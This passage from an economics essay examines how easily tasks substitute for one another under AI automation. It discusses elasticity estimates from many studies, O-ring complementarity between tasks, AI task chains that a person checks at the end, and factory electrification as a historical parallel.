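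AI could also help the people who do the remaining tasks. Jones and Tonetti rule this out by assuming that a better computer does not make a worker better at a task done purely by hand. Coey objects that people and machines often do a task together, and that AI may make people more productive at the bottlenecks. Once the automated tasks cost nothing, the remaining ones account for all costs, so a 1 percent productivity gain in them raises output by 1 percent. If AI helped electricians, nurses and everyone else in the remaining two thirds of the economy do 25 percent more, the limit for cognitive work at σ = 0.3 would rise from 1.19 to 1.49, even if nobody changed jobs.

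### Why losing a task costs more than improving it gains

If σ is below 1, a task's cost share shrinks as the task becomes plentiful and grows as it becomes scarce, so further improvements are worth less and less while further losses do more and more damage. In an example Neely quotes from Jones and Tonetti's paper, making tasks worth 1 percent of GDP ten times more productive raises output by less than 1 percent, but making them ten times less productive reduces it by 68 percent.

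Both numbers follow from the CES formula with s = 0.01 and σ = 0.2. The loss multiplies the task's term by 10⁴, from 0.01 to 100, so the task's share of costs rises from 1 percent to 99 percent. The result depends heavily on σ, as the table shows. The last column assumes a labour-only economy in which workers have had time to move where they are most needed.

| σ | Tenfold gain, nobody moves | Tenfold loss, nobody moves | Tenfold loss, workers move |
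|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +0.25% | −68% | −6.3% |
| 0.3 | +0.4% | −39% | −5.5% |
| 0.5 | +0.9% | −8.3% | −4.2% |
| 1 | +2.3% | −2.3% | −2.3% |

The direction of the asymmetry depends on σ, though Neely writes that only its size depends on the model's assumptions. Gains and losses are about equal when σ is 1, and gains are larger when σ is above 1. A σ below 1 is the natural assumption for tasks that a business cannot do without, at least in the short run.

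Neely gives two examples from November 2026. A new router at a radio facility in Arkansas flooded the US aviation network with data and grounded flights across the country. Days later, the system that calculates the weight and balance of Delta's aircraft failed. The calculation costs almost nothing, but an aircraft cannot leave without it, so the airline delayed more than 1,000 flights while crews did it another way.

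The Delta crews' workarounds correspond to the last column of the table. If people can step in, the loss at σ = 0.2 falls from 68 percent to about 6 percent, with 6 percent of the workforce doing a job that used to take 1 percent. This only works if people still know how to do the job. Neely points out that manual skill decays because the automated system works well, and that adding backup systems does not help when the automation layer fails. A firm that keeps some staff in practice gives up a little of the gain from automation, which is small anyway because the limit is low, and avoids most of a much larger loss.

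The same arithmetic lies behind Jones's warning that AI's dangers may arrive before its benefits.

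## How easily tasks replace one another

Nobody has measured the elasticity of substitution (σ) between the tasks AI can do and those it cannot, so forecasters borrow a value from studies of machines and workers, of occupations, or of consumer spending. Published values range from about 0.3 to more than 10, partly because the studies measure different things.

### Machines and workers

The largest body of evidence is about capital and labour. Most researchers compare the amounts of capital and labour that businesses use with what each costs, and estimate σ from the slope of that relationship.

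*Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2021) collected 3,186 estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor from 121 studies. The average was 0.9, close to the value of 1 that most macroeconomic models assume. The paper then tested for publication bias. The size of an estimate should not depend on its margin of error, but the noisier estimates tended to be larger, which suggests that researchers adjusted their methods until they got a clearly positive number. Correcting for this lowered the average to 0.5. Giving more weight to studies that compare industries rather than countries, and that use the cost of capital as well as wages, lowered it again to 0.3, with an upper bound of 0.6.

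The last step is the most debatable. Gechert and colleagues accept that the choice of best methods is subjective. The cost of capital is also hard to measure, because firms own most of their machines and pay no rent on them. Random errors in measuring that cost pull the estimated slope towards zero, so the 0.3 may be too low.

Oberfield and Raval (2021), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 to 0.7 for US manufacturing, with a slight decline since the 1970s. They built this estimate from data on individual plants in the Census of Manufactures for 1987 to 2007, using local differences in wages to measure how plants respond to more expensive labour. They compared plants within the same year, so they did not have to assume how technology changed over time. Young (2025) estimated 0.4 to 0.5 from US industry data, using a formula that also includes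 the materials and services that firms buy.

Jones and Tonetti treat all these numbers as upper limits on σ between tasks. Suppose σ is 0.3 and wages rise by 10 percent relative to the cost of machines. If machines keep doing the same tasks, machinery per worker rises by 3 percent. But higher wages also make it worthwhile to automate a few more tasks, which might add another 2 percent. A researcher would see a 5 percent rise and report an elasticity of 0.5.

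This reasoning is sound for the average task, but it allows a wide range of values for σ. If the true capital–labour figure is 0.6, σ between tasks could be 0.5. Jones and Tonetti's baseline of 0.3 comes from the bottom of the published range. An average over all tasks also does not limit σ between two particular groups, such as computer work and manual work.

### The falling income share of computers

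Jones and Tonetti also cite the falling income share of computers as a sign that σ is below 1. In US private business, the share of income paid to information technology rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the dot-com boom, then fell to 3.0 percent even as computing power soared. (The lower figures in Jones's 2025 talk were shares of GDP.)

The size of the fall in computers' share gives some idea of how far σ is below 1. In the CES formula, the ratio of computers' share to the share of everything else is proportional to their relative price raised to the power 1 − σ. If computing became ten times cheaper relative to other inputs after 2000, a σ of 0.3 would have reduced its share from 4.3 to 0.9 percent. The actual fall to 3.0 percent implies a σ of 0.84 under that assumption, or 0.92 if computing became a hundred times cheaper. On its own, the computer evidence suggests that σ is much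 closer to 1 than to 0.3.

Jones and Tonetti's model is still consistent with a low σ, because computers kept taking over new tasks, such as navigation and payments, and each new task added to their share. A low σ with many new tasks fits the figures as well as a high σ with few. New tasks would also explain why the share rose in the 1990s, when computing was already getting cheaper. If spending on AI chips raises the share, that would not prove that σ is above 1, because new tasks could again explain the rise.

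The fall in the computer share may also have causes unrelated to σ. Firms bought a lot of equipment during the dot-com boom, so measuring from the peak exaggerates the decline. Firms seldom record how much income each type of equipment earns, so statisticians have to estimate it. The computer share is decent evidence that σ is below 1, but it is too imprecise to show whether σ is 0.3 or 0.9.

### Occupations and skill groups

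Korinek and colleagues use a σ of 0.5 in their scenarios for 2030. They took it from a 2022 paper by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who relied on Anders Humlum's 2019 study of industrial robots in Denmark. Humlum estimated how easily firms substitute among three groups of occupations. His estimate is closer to substitution between tasks than the capital–labour estimates are, but it is a single estimate and the groups are very broad.

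Other occupation studies find values above 1. *The Labor Market Impact of Occupation-Specific Technical Change* (Carpena and Galle, 2026) cites 1.78 from Burstein, Morales and Vogel, who studied computerisation, and 1.34 from Caunedo, Jaume and Keller, who studied new equipment more broadly. Both numbers measure how far the whole economy shifts towards an occupation's output when that output becomes cheaper.

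Much of the gap probably comes from the level at which substitution is measured. A car factory cannot make up for missing welders by hiring accountants, but if accounting becomes cheap, customers across the economy can buy more financial advice and fewer cars. Humlum's estimate mostly leaves out this switching between products, while the economy-wide estimates include it.

Some high elasticities measure how readily a machine replaces a person at the same work, not how readily one task replaces another. Carpena and Galle report elasticities between workers and equipment within an occupation that range from 0.65 for technicians to 3.27 for routine workers using information technology. They know of no direct estimates by occupation for language models, so they assume values between 0.9 and 3.

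*Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) provides some early evidence on AI itself, from the spending records of companies that use the expense-management service Ramp. Among the firms that had relied most on online freelancers, each dollar cut from freelance spending came with 3 cents of extra spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. Among firms that had relied on freelancers somewhat less, it was 30 cents. The true savings are smaller, because these figures leave out the cost of the firms' own engineers and of other AI suppliers. Even so, AI seems to be a cheap replacement for some freelance work. This is a reason for forecasters to assume that AI takes over a larger share of tasks, but it is not evidence about σ between those tasks and the rest.

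Estimates of how easily skilled and unskilled workers can replace one another can depend heavily on a statistical choice. In *Skilled and Unskilled Labor Are Less Substitutable than Commonly Thought*, Havranek, Irsova and colleagues (2021) gathered 729 estimates of this elasticity of substitution, which averaged 1.9, and concluded that the true US figure was 0.6 to 0.9. *Publication and Attenuation Biases in Measuring Skill Substitution* (2024), by the same team, put the average at 4, with a lower bound of 2.

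The reversal comes from which number was corrected for publication bias, which inflates whatever number researchers report. Correcting σ lowers it, while correcting 1/σ lowers 1/σ and so raises σ. Most of the underlying studies estimate 1/σ, by measuring how the supply of skilled workers affects their relative pay. The 2024 result is more convincing because it corrects 1/σ, but it is still a poor guide to σ between tasks, since graduates and non-graduates can often do the same task.

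### What consumers buy

Consumers can also replace one task with another by changing what they buy. Farming's share of US GDP has shrunk to 1 to 2 percent, which fits a σ below 1 between products. By contrast, the textile industry's share of the economy grew during Britain's industrial revolution, when mechanisation made cloth far cheaper. But Britain exported much of that cloth, so the industry could grow far beyond what British households wanted to buy.

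Such comparisons also mix up the effects of price and income. Richer people spend a smaller share of their income on food even if food prices don't change, so farming's decline makes food look less replaceable than it is.

Models of the whole economy usually set σ just below 1 between consumer products and much lower within production. In their main example, Baqaee and Farhi use 0.9 for consumers choosing among industries. For businesses, they use 0.5 between a firm's purchased inputs and its own workers and machines, and 0.001 among the purchased inputs. The last value is nearly zero because inputs such as a bakery's flour and packaging cannot replace each other. Baqaee and Farhi assume these values, but Enghin Atalay's 2017 estimates for US industries also put substitution among purchased inputs close to zero.

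### Remote work during the pandemic

Matthew Barnett argued for a very high σ in a 2025 article for the research group Epoch AI. He had an AI model label every task in the O*NET database and found that people could do 34 percent of them remotely. He then estimated how much US output would grow if AI multiplied the number of remote workers by 100 to 1,000 and half of the people it displaced moved to in-person work. Output would roughly double with σ at 0.5 and rise more than tenfold with σ at 10, which Barnett thinks is more realistic.

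Barnett's main evidence is the COVID-19 pandemic. About a third of US workers switched to remote work in 2020, but GDP fell by only about 9 percent between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020. He attributes much of that fall to people who stopped working altogether. Fitting the CES formula to US data since 2008 gave a σ of 12.9, which he says deserves "a huge grain of salt". As a check, he cites the estimate of 4 for skilled and unskilled workers. His lower bound of 0.5 comes from models of how consumers choose between food and other goods.

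The pandemic evidence does not support such a high value. The switch to remote work changed where people did their tasks. A lawyer who began working from home still reviewed contracts, so the switch cannot show whether more contract review would make up for fewer roof repairs. The tasks that moved online were also the easiest to move, and government payments supported spending. Barnett himself notes that GDP may not have captured a loss of quality when, for example, doctors saw patients by video.

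Barnett anticipates part of this objection. He suggests that the economy may have coped because far more than a third of tasks could be done remotely, in which case AI could take over more work and the effect would still be very large. But if half of all work could be done remotely and σ were 0.5, output could rise to only 3 times its starting level with half the displaced people moving to in-person work. With Barnett's preferred σ of 10 and his original 34 percent, 100 times as many remote workers would raise output about 30-fold.

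A high σ for the whole economy can also hide a bottleneck. A health service might offer online and clinic appointments, each taking an hour of staff time. An online appointment takes 54 minutes of remote work and 6 minutes in person, for a blood test. A clinic appointment takes 6 minutes of remote work and 54 in person. Patients like both equally. With 50 hours of each kind of work, the service provides 50 appointments of each type, or 100 in total.

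Now AI supplies more remote work. If remote hours double to 100, the service moves patients online and provides 150 appointments. Each extra remote hour adds one appointment, just as an extra in-person hour would, so a researcher would conclude that the two are perfect substitutes. This continues until remote work reaches 450 hours, when all 500 appointments are online and the blood tests take up all 50 in-person hours. After that, more remote work adds no appointments. At 50,000 remote hours, a thousand times the starting amount, the researcher would predict 50,050 appointments, but the service would still provide 500.

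The real economy has many more products and less rigid ones, but the same thing can happen wherever each product needs at least a little in-person work. Data from small changes mostly show the easy substitutions, but Barnett's calculation multiplies remote work by at least 100, far beyond anything in his data.

Several estimates for production are below his value of 0.5, so it is not a safe lower bound either. With σ at 0.3, the same calculation would raise output by about 50 percent instead of doubling it, which would still be a very large gain.

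### How finely to divide tasks, and how long to wait

There is no single σ for an economy, because it depends on what counts as a task. Oberfield and Raval's method shows why estimates tend to rise with the size of the unit. When wages rise, each plant may use more machines. In addition, plants that already rely on machines can undercut their rivals and take their customers, so the industry uses less labour even if no plant changes its methods. In an earlier version of their paper, Raval and Oberfield showed that the overall elasticity is a weighted average of the two effects:

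σ(industry) = (1 − χ)·σ(plant) + χ·ε

Here ε measures how readily customers switch between plants' products when prices change, and χ, which ranges from 0 to 1, measures how much plants differ in their reliance on machines. If σ within plants is 0.4, ε is 4 and χ is 0.05, the industry's σ is 0.58. If all plants were alike, χ would be zero and the industry's σ would equal the σ within plants.

An earlier version of the meta-analysis, *Death to the Cobb-Douglas Production Function?*, named the use of aggregated data as one reason published estimates are so high. This increase is a distortion when studying a single factory, but some of it reflects real substitution that a GDP forecast should include.

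Dividing work more finely usually lowers σ. For example, reading a contract and correcting it are harder to substitute for each other than legal work and engineering are. But a fine enough division also separates alternative ways of doing the same thing, such as answering a customer by phone or by email, and these are good substitutes. Firms can also redraw the boundaries between tasks. *The Economic Impacts of Generative AI on the Structure of Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2025) treats production as a sequence of steps that firms group into tasks and then into jobs, so what counts as a task depends partly on how a firm organises the work.

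Even two models with the same formula may apply σ to different things, so a value taken from one may be wrong for the other. In Jones and Tonetti's model, people and machines are perfect substitutes within a task. Korinek and colleagues apply their σ of 0.5 to single performances of a task, so a contract reviewed by AI is an imperfect substitute for another contract reviewed by a person. Each contract needs its own review, and reviewing one ten times does not help with the next. AI used in only some offices therefore leaves bottlenecks in the others.

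Substitution is also easier over longer periods. A hospital that suddenly has unlimited diagnoses still needs the same number of nurses next week. Over ten years, it can buy different equipment and choose treatments that need less nursing. *The Elasticity of Substitution between Skilled and Unskilled Labor*, a thesis from Charles University in Prague, similarly concludes that skilled and unskilled workers are imperfect substitutes in the long run and that short-run substitution is mostly limited.

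A longer horizon justifies a higher σ only to the extent that methods and products change. Workers may also retrain for the remaining tasks, but the earlier formula for moving workers already includes the resulting increase in supply, so raising σ to reflect retraining would count its benefit twice.

### Do past estimates apply to AI?

AI could change how easily capital replaces labour, and in the models that Trammell and Korinek review in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, this change typically speeds up growth. Lashkari, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Scale*, add that the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour need not be fixed. Training or fine-tuning a model for a task costs the same however often a firm then uses it, so AI has its greatest advantage in tasks done on a large scale. A firm that inspects a million parts a year may automate inspection after a small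 rise in wages, while a workshop that inspects a thousand would not. Elasticities estimated from machines without such fixed costs may therefore be a poor guide to how businesses will respond.

Both arguments concern AI replacing people at the same work. A forecaster who accepts them should raise the estimated share of tasks that AI takes over and leave σ between tasks unchanged. Automating legal opinions, for example, doesn't make them a better substitute for hip operations. AI could, however, affect σ indirectly by helping people invent products that need less of the scarce work. Jones and Tonetti's model has a fixed list of tasks, and inventions only provide new ways to perform them. They considered adding new products but left them out to keep the model simple.

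A more serious problem is that researchers estimated these elasticities from ordinary differences in wages and prices, while AI might make some tasks hundreds of times more abundant. As in the health service example, σ may fall as the easy substitutions run out. It may also rise if an extreme shortage of some kind of work leads people to find a way around it. The CES formula allows for neither change because σ is constant in it.

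### Choosing a range

| What replaces what | Source | σ |
|---|---|---|
| Machines and workers, many countries | Gechert and colleagues | 0.3, or 0.5 without the preference for certain methods |
| Machines and workers, US manufacturing | Oberfield and Raval | 0.5–0.7 |
| Machines and workers, US industries | Young | 0.4–0.5 |
| Three occupation groups | Humlum | about 0.5 |
| Consumer products from different industries | Baqaee and Farhi | 0.9 (assumed) |
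| Output of different occupations, whole economy | Caunedo, Jaume and Keller; Burstein, Morales and Vogel | 1.34; 1.78 |
| Skilled and unskilled workers | *Publication and Attenuation Biases in Measuring Skill Substitution* | 4 |
| Remote and in-person work | Barnett | 12.9 |

For AI that affects much of the economy, a reasonable range for σ is 0.2 to 0.5 over the first few years and 0.3 to 0.75 over a decade or more. For a calculation that uses only one value, 0.5 is the best choice. The lower ends follow Jones and Tonetti, and the upper end of 0.75 is slightly above Oberfield and Raval's highest estimate, to allow for some switching between products. For steps within a single product, a range from near zero to 0.5 makes more sense.

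These ranges are a judgement, and values above 1 are possible. The occupation studies support them for moderate changes, such as a fall of a third in the cost of bookkeeping, but σ has little effect on the result in such cases. For a hundredfold increase in cognitive work, a σ above 1 would mean output could grow without limit while the supply of building, nursing and repair work stayed the same. That assumption needs an explanation of how most products would come to need almost none of that work.

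It is best to run the calculation at both ends of the range. At the low end, making all cognitive work free raises output by only about a tenth if nobody changes jobs, so the forecast depends mainly on when machines can also do most physical work. At the high end, automating cognitive work could transform the economy without any progress in robotics. But most of that gain would require an enormous supply of cognitive work, so the forecast would depend heavily on how fast companies can build data centres.

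## Tasks that depend on each other within a job

Most jobs combine tasks that all affect the result, so automating one changes what the others are worth. Estimates built from cost shares leave out this effect because they add up the savings on each task separately. If software takes over a lawyer's drafting, for example, they do not count any change in how well the same lawyer reviews contracts or advises clients.

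### O-ring production

Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, described production in which a mistake in any one of several tasks can ruin the product. The name comes from the space shuttle Challenger, which was lost in 1986 because a rubber seal called an O-ring failed. In the simplest version, output is the product of the qualities of all the tasks:

Y = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

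Each task's quality, q, lies between 0 and 1 and is the fraction of the product's value that survives that task. A product that needs ten tasks keeps 90 percent of its full value if each has a quality of 0.99, but only 35 percent if each has a quality of 0.9. Kremer used this to explain why wages rise steeply with skill and why the most careful workers tend to work together.

Because the task qualities are multiplied, improving one task also raises output more when the other tasks are done well. Raising one quality from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 0.08 to output if the other nine are at 0.99, but only 0.03 if they are at 0.9. Multiplying inputs corresponds to a σ of 1 in the CES formula, so the cap on quality limits output here, rather than a low σ.

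### What workers do with the time they save

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies Kremer's formula to a single worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. The more time the worker spends on a task, the better the result. A firm can rent a machine that does a task at a fixed quality, which leaves the worker more time for the other tasks.

Suppose a job has four tasks, the quality of each equals the share of time the worker spends on it, and output is the product of the four qualities. A worker who divides their time equally among the tasks achieves 0.25 on each, so output is 0.25⁴, or 1/256. If a machine of quality θ takes over one task, the worker can spend a third of the time on each of the other three. Output becomes θ × (1/3)³, or θ/27, which is higher than before if θ is above 27/256, or about 0.105. Leaving aside its rent, the machine can be worth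 using even if it does the task less than half as well as the worker did.

A machine that matched the worker's 0.25 would multiply output by 2.4. Adding up tasks one at a time would give a much smaller estimate, because a worker who saves a quarter of the time can make only a third more of the same product.

The model in the essay *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* (2026) implies that automating k of a job's n tasks raises output if the machines' quality on those tasks is more than ((n − k)/n)^((n − k)/k) times what the worker used to achieve. When only one task is automated, this threshold is 50 percent in a job with two tasks and falls towards 37 percent as the number of tasks grows.

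These results rest on the generous assumption that quality rises in proportion to time. If quality rose only with the square root of time, the machine in the four-task job would need 65 percent of the worker's old quality instead of 42 percent, and an equally good machine would raise output by only 54 percent. Some abilities also do not depend on time. On their podcast, in *The classic model that shows why AI exposure could increase wages*, Benzell and Fradkin (2026) give the example of a tall basketball player, who could not exchange height for agility if height stopped mattering.

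### Why firms may automate several tasks at once

Gans and Goldfarb find that automating one task changes the return to automating others, so firms may automate several tasks together. They also find that pay can rise while some tasks still need a person. The four-task job shows how all three results arise. Suppose a full unit of output sells for $1,000, and a machine can do any task at a quality of 0.5 and rents for $30 per task.

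| Tasks automated | Worker's quality on each remaining task | Value of output | Rent | Left after rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | $4 | $0 | $4 |
| 1 | 0.33 | $19 | $30 | −$11 |
| 2 | 0.5 | $62.50 | $60 | $2.50 |
| 3 | 1 | $125 | $90 | $35 |
| 4 | – | $62.50 | $120 | −$57.50 |

Automating one or two tasks leaves the firm worse off than automating none, but automating three leaves almost nine times as much to divide between the firm and the worker. If machines improved gradually, this firm would not use them until their quality reached about 0.455, and would then automate three tasks at once.

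The worker's pay could rise from at most $4 to as much as $35, because the three machines multiply the value of the one task that still needs a person. But it would not keep rising as machines improved, because a firm would pay at most the difference between its income with the worker and its income from machines alone. If the price stayed at $1,000, that maximum would reach about $135 at a machine quality of 0.75, then fall to $73 at 0.95 and, with a perfect machine, to $30, the rent on the fourth machine.

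Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure indices, which add up the risk to each task, overstate how many workers AI will displace when tasks are complements. This is a good criticism, but higher output per worker does not guarantee more jobs. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* gives the example of ten workers who each make one calculator a day. If each learns to make ten and customers still want only ten a day in total, nine workers lose their jobs. Employment in the occupation grows only if lower prices increase sales enough.

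### Several AI steps with one human check

Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, give another reason why gains may come in bursts. They model production as a sequence of steps. When AI does a single step, a person has to check the result. When AI does several consecutive steps, which they call a chain, the person checks only the result of the last one. A data scientist might define a business question, have AI fetch the data, analyse it and draft a report, then check the report and present it.

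If the chain fails, the person asks the AI to try again. With t as the time it takes to give instructions and check one attempt, and q₁, q₂ and so on as the AI's chances of success at each step, the expected time is

t/(q₁ × q₂ × …)

Adding a step makes failure more likely but requires no extra check. The next table gives an example from the paper, with its time units read as minutes.

| Step | By hand | Instructing AI and checking one attempt | AI's chance of success |
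|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| B | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| C | 8 | 4 | 90% |

Taken separately, A and B are quicker by hand and C is quicker with AI, and the job takes 35.4 minutes. If AI does all three in a chain, the job takes 4/(0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6 minutes. The firm should therefore give B to AI even though AI usually fails at it, because doing B by hand would break the chain and the person would then do A as well.

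The model assumes that checking C takes 4 minutes no matter how many steps came before it. Demirer and colleagues accept that longer chains may take longer to check, but point out that chaining still saves time if the extra checking takes less time than the added step would. In this example, the chain saves time over the separate arrangement as long as each attempt takes less than about 9 minutes of the person's time. The model also assumes that every new attempt has the same chance of success, which is more doubtful. An AI that has misunderstood what a client wants may make the same mistake each time, and the final report may still look fine.

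### Slow gains followed by fast ones

Demirer and colleagues use steps B and C to show what happens as AI improves. They measure AI quality by α, which runs from 0 to 1, and set the chance of success at α¹¹ for the difficult step B and α for C.

| AI quality α | Quickest arrangement | Expected minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or lower | Both by hand | 14 |
| 0.7 | B by hand, AI does C | 11.7 |
| 0.9 | B by hand, AI does C | 10.4 |
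| 0.95 | AI does both as a chain | 7.4 |
| 1 | AI does both as a chain | 4 |

Improvements in α save no time below 0.5. Above that, they save time slowly until α reaches about 0.924, where chaining becomes worthwhile. A small improvement just above that point saves nearly 30 times as much time as one just below it, although total time does not drop suddenly there. A forecaster who extrapolated the trend between 0.7 and 0.9 would badly underestimate the gains above 0.924.

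National output should rise more smoothly than this, because different firms and jobs will cross their thresholds at different times. Demirer and colleagues show that, under further assumptions, an economy made up of such firms follows the CES formula with σ below 1.

The gains also depend on the order of the steps. In another of their examples, a job has two steps that suit AI fairly well and two that do not. If the two kinds alternate, the firm uses no AI and the job takes 28 minutes. If the suitable steps are next to each other, AI does both and the job takes 24 minutes. An early draft by Demirer and colleagues compares lecturing with tutoring. A lecturer could hand research, examples and slides to AI as one block of preparation, but a tutor does similar work in short bursts between exchanges with the student.

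### Three tests of the chaining model

Demirer and colleagues tested the model on two sets of workflows. For the first, they asked GPT-5-mini to put the O*NET tasks for 872 occupations in the order people would do them. The second had 13,482 steps from 525 groups of business processes, such as procurement, and practitioners had recorded the order of the steps. The researchers used records of Claude conversations to label the O*NET tasks that people already did with AI. They then transferred these labels to the business steps by matching similar descriptions, but this worked poorly. Only 4 percent of the business steps counted as done with AI, compared with 13 percent of the O*NET tasks.

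| Prediction | Occupations | Business processes |
|---|---|---|
| AI steps occur in runs | Average run of 1.45 steps | Average run of 1.16 steps |
| AI use is more likely next to other AI steps | 4 to 6 percentage points for each immediate neighbour | Not tested |
| Scattered exposure reduces AI use | No clear effect (−0.01 to −0.09 standard deviations) | −0.26 to −0.35 standard deviations |

In both datasets, runs of AI steps were longer than chance would produce, based on a comparison with 1,000 random rearrangements of the same steps. Most AI steps were still not next to another AI step.

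The test of neighbours compared similar tasks in different occupations, starting from a sample of 10,708. AI was 11 percentage points more likely to do a task if it also did a neighbouring one. The figure fell to 4 to 6 points once the researchers allowed for differences between kinds of work, which is still large when AI does only 13 percent of tasks overall. Steps two places away had no clear effect. They should have mattered too if the pattern only reflected some occupations using more AI than others. But neighbouring tasks may still resemble each other, so AI may do both because it is good at both.

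To measure how scattered the exposed steps are, the researchers counted the tasks that would remain if each run of consecutive exposed steps were merged into one, then divided by the original number of steps. A five-step process with two neighbouring exposed steps scores 0.8. If those two steps were apart, it would score 1. The researchers then compared workflows with the same share of exposed steps. In the February 2026 draft, they reported that occupations with more scattered exposure used AI substantially less, but in the October version they no longer find a clear effect for occupations.

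Demirer and colleagues suggest that the effect shows up only in the business processes because people recorded the order of those steps, while GPT-5-mini estimated it for the occupations. This is plausible, but the business processes have much poorer data on AI use and cover a narrower part of the economy. All three tests also measure associations, so they don't show what would happen if a firm rearranged its work. The evidence for runs and neighbours is reasonably good, but it is too early to lower an economy-wide estimate on the grounds that exposure is scattered.

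### Exposure concentrated in a few tasks

The effect on employment depends on how concentrated AI exposure is in particular tasks, regardless of the order of the steps. Suppose two jobs each have ten tasks and an average exposure of 30 percent. In one job, AI can do 30 percent of every task. In the other, it can do three tasks completely and none of the rest, so the worker can move all the time saved to the other seven.

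Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, compared these patterns using about 58 million LinkedIn profiles and 14 million job advertisements from US listed companies. They used a language model to search the profiles for descriptions of what each company used AI to do, and found more than a million uses. They compared the wording of each use with O*NET tasks and treated the closest matches as exposed. They then calculated the average exposure for each occupation in each company, and its dispersion, which is higher when exposure is concentrated in a few tasks.

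Companies that use AI also tend to be larger and faster-growing, so a simple comparison could mistake the effects of success for those of AI. Hampole and colleagues therefore predicted each firm's use of AI from the growth of AI staff at other firms from which it usually hired. An increase of one standard deviation in average exposure reduced an occupation's share of its firm's employment by about 14 percent, while the same increase in dispersion raised that share by 8 percent. A job that scored one standard deviation higher on both would lose about 7 percent of its share, half as much as with higher average exposure alone.

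Job advertisements support the explanation that workers shift to other tasks. When a task's exposure to AI rose by one standard deviation, employers reduced the related skills' share of the job's requirements by 4.5 percent. Firms that used AI also grew, which offset much of the remaining loss. Overall, the most exposed jobs' share of employment rose slightly relative to that of less exposed jobs.

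The data end in 2023 and mostly cover AI built for specific purposes, such as assessing credit risk. A general-purpose model can attempt most of what an office worker does, so its effects may be less concentrated. The 8 percent figure is good evidence that concentration matters, but it may be too high for newer AI.

### How to spot a job where these effects matter

A forecaster can start by asking whether poor work on one task spoils the whole result, and whether extra time would improve the tasks that remain. A management consultant who saves time on slides can spend it with clients, and better advice may make the whole project more valuable. A security guard who no longer has to write reports may have more idle time without guarding the building any better.

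A job's risk of automation also depends on how many core tasks it has. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* contrasts consultants, who have seven or eight, with long-haul truck drivers, whose work is mostly driving. If automating a task costs a firm $10 million, the investment is far more attractive when that task is the last one a human does, because the firm then saves the whole wage. A truck driver may therefore be at greater risk than a consultant despite a lower exposure score. However, drivers also inspect vehicles and secure loads, and someone would still have to do that.

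Some tasks help workers stay good at others. A lawyer who never drafts contracts, for instance, may become worse at reviewing them. In Trammell's *Workflows and Automation* (2026), automating the first few of a group of related tasks adds little or nothing to output, because workers keep doing some of them to maintain their skills. Automating the rest adds more.

Finally, it helps to list the steps in order and mark where a person is needed. Suppose a contract takes a lawyer six steps of an hour each, and AI can do three of them, each with a 90 percent chance of success. Instructing the AI and checking an attempt takes 20 minutes. If the three steps are next to each other, the AI does them as a chain and the contract takes about 3 hours 27 minutes, a saving of 42 percent. If the lawyer has to work between them, it takes about 4 hours 7 minutes, a saving of 31 percent. Both versions have an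 exposure score of 50 percent. At a 60 percent chance of success, the savings would be 25 and 22 percent, so the order matters less when AI is unreliable.

Adjustments for O-ring effects belong in estimates for particular occupations and should have less weight in a national total. Benzell and Fradkin put the importance of these effects at about 80 percent for an individual worker but only 20 to 30 percent for the economy. Their numbers are rough guesses, but they are right that the effects matter less for the economy, because firms can redesign jobs and customers can switch to products with different weak points.

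## Redesigning production around AI

Every estimate so far starts from a list of the tasks people do today, but firms can change the list. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans describes a radiologist who classifies images and advises other doctors, while technical staff maintain the quality of the software. Once AI classifies the images, the hospital might add oversight of the AI to the radiologist's job or hire a specialist for it. A forecast that keeps the old job descriptions would miss either change.

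Bigger redesigns change how much human work the whole organisation needs. The best-known case is the electrification of factories, where most of the gains came about 40 years after the technology appeared.

### From a central shaft to single motors

A nineteenth-century factory usually had one steam engine or waterwheel, which turned a long overhead shaft. Belts ran from the shaft to the machines, so the machines had to stand close to the shaft and the building had to be strong enough to support it.

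In a 1990 article, *The Dynamo and the Computer*, the economic historian Paul David compared this history with that of computers. Economists at the time were puzzled that computers had done so little for productivity growth. David pointed out that electricity would have looked just as disappointing in 1900. The light bulb was two decades old, but only 3 percent of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in factories.

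Many manufacturers first added electric motors to the equipment they already had. In this "group drive" system, each motor turned a shorter shaft that served several related machines. Under "unit drive", which spread in the 1920s, every machine had its own motor. This let manufacturers put up light single-storey buildings, place machines in the order the work required, and change one department without stopping the rest of the plant. In *From Shafts to Wires*, Devine (1983) traces the shift from 1880 to 1930 and finds that the energy savings mattered less than the extra output from the same labour and capital.

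David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, report that electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50 percent in 1919 to nearly 80 percent in 1929. TFP growth in US manufacturing rose from less than 1 percent a year over about three decades to more than 5 percent a year in the 1920s, and it sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups. These gains were delayed mainly because electricity became much cheaper only after about 1914 and because it did not pay to scrap a working factory built for steam or water power.

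A calculation from cost shares would have missed nearly all of this. If power made up 3 percent of a manufacturer's costs in 1919, free power would have saved only 3 percent, yet manufacturing TFP rose by 76 percent over the following decade. Electrification was not the only cause, because mass immigration had ended, wages had jumped, and Ford's assembly line was spreading. But David and Wright find that capital became more productive in the industries that electrified most, which suggests that electrification accounts for a good part of the surge.

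### The case for new systems

In 1995 Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg generalized from such cases, describing technologies like the electric motor as "opening up new opportunities rather than offering complete, final solutions" (quoted by David and Wright). Users have to invent the rest, and a better motor or chip makes those inventions more valuable. In 2019 Bresnahan applied this to AI, arguing that its early commercial successes, such as product recommendations in online shops, came from new production systems and involved little task-by-task replacement of workers.

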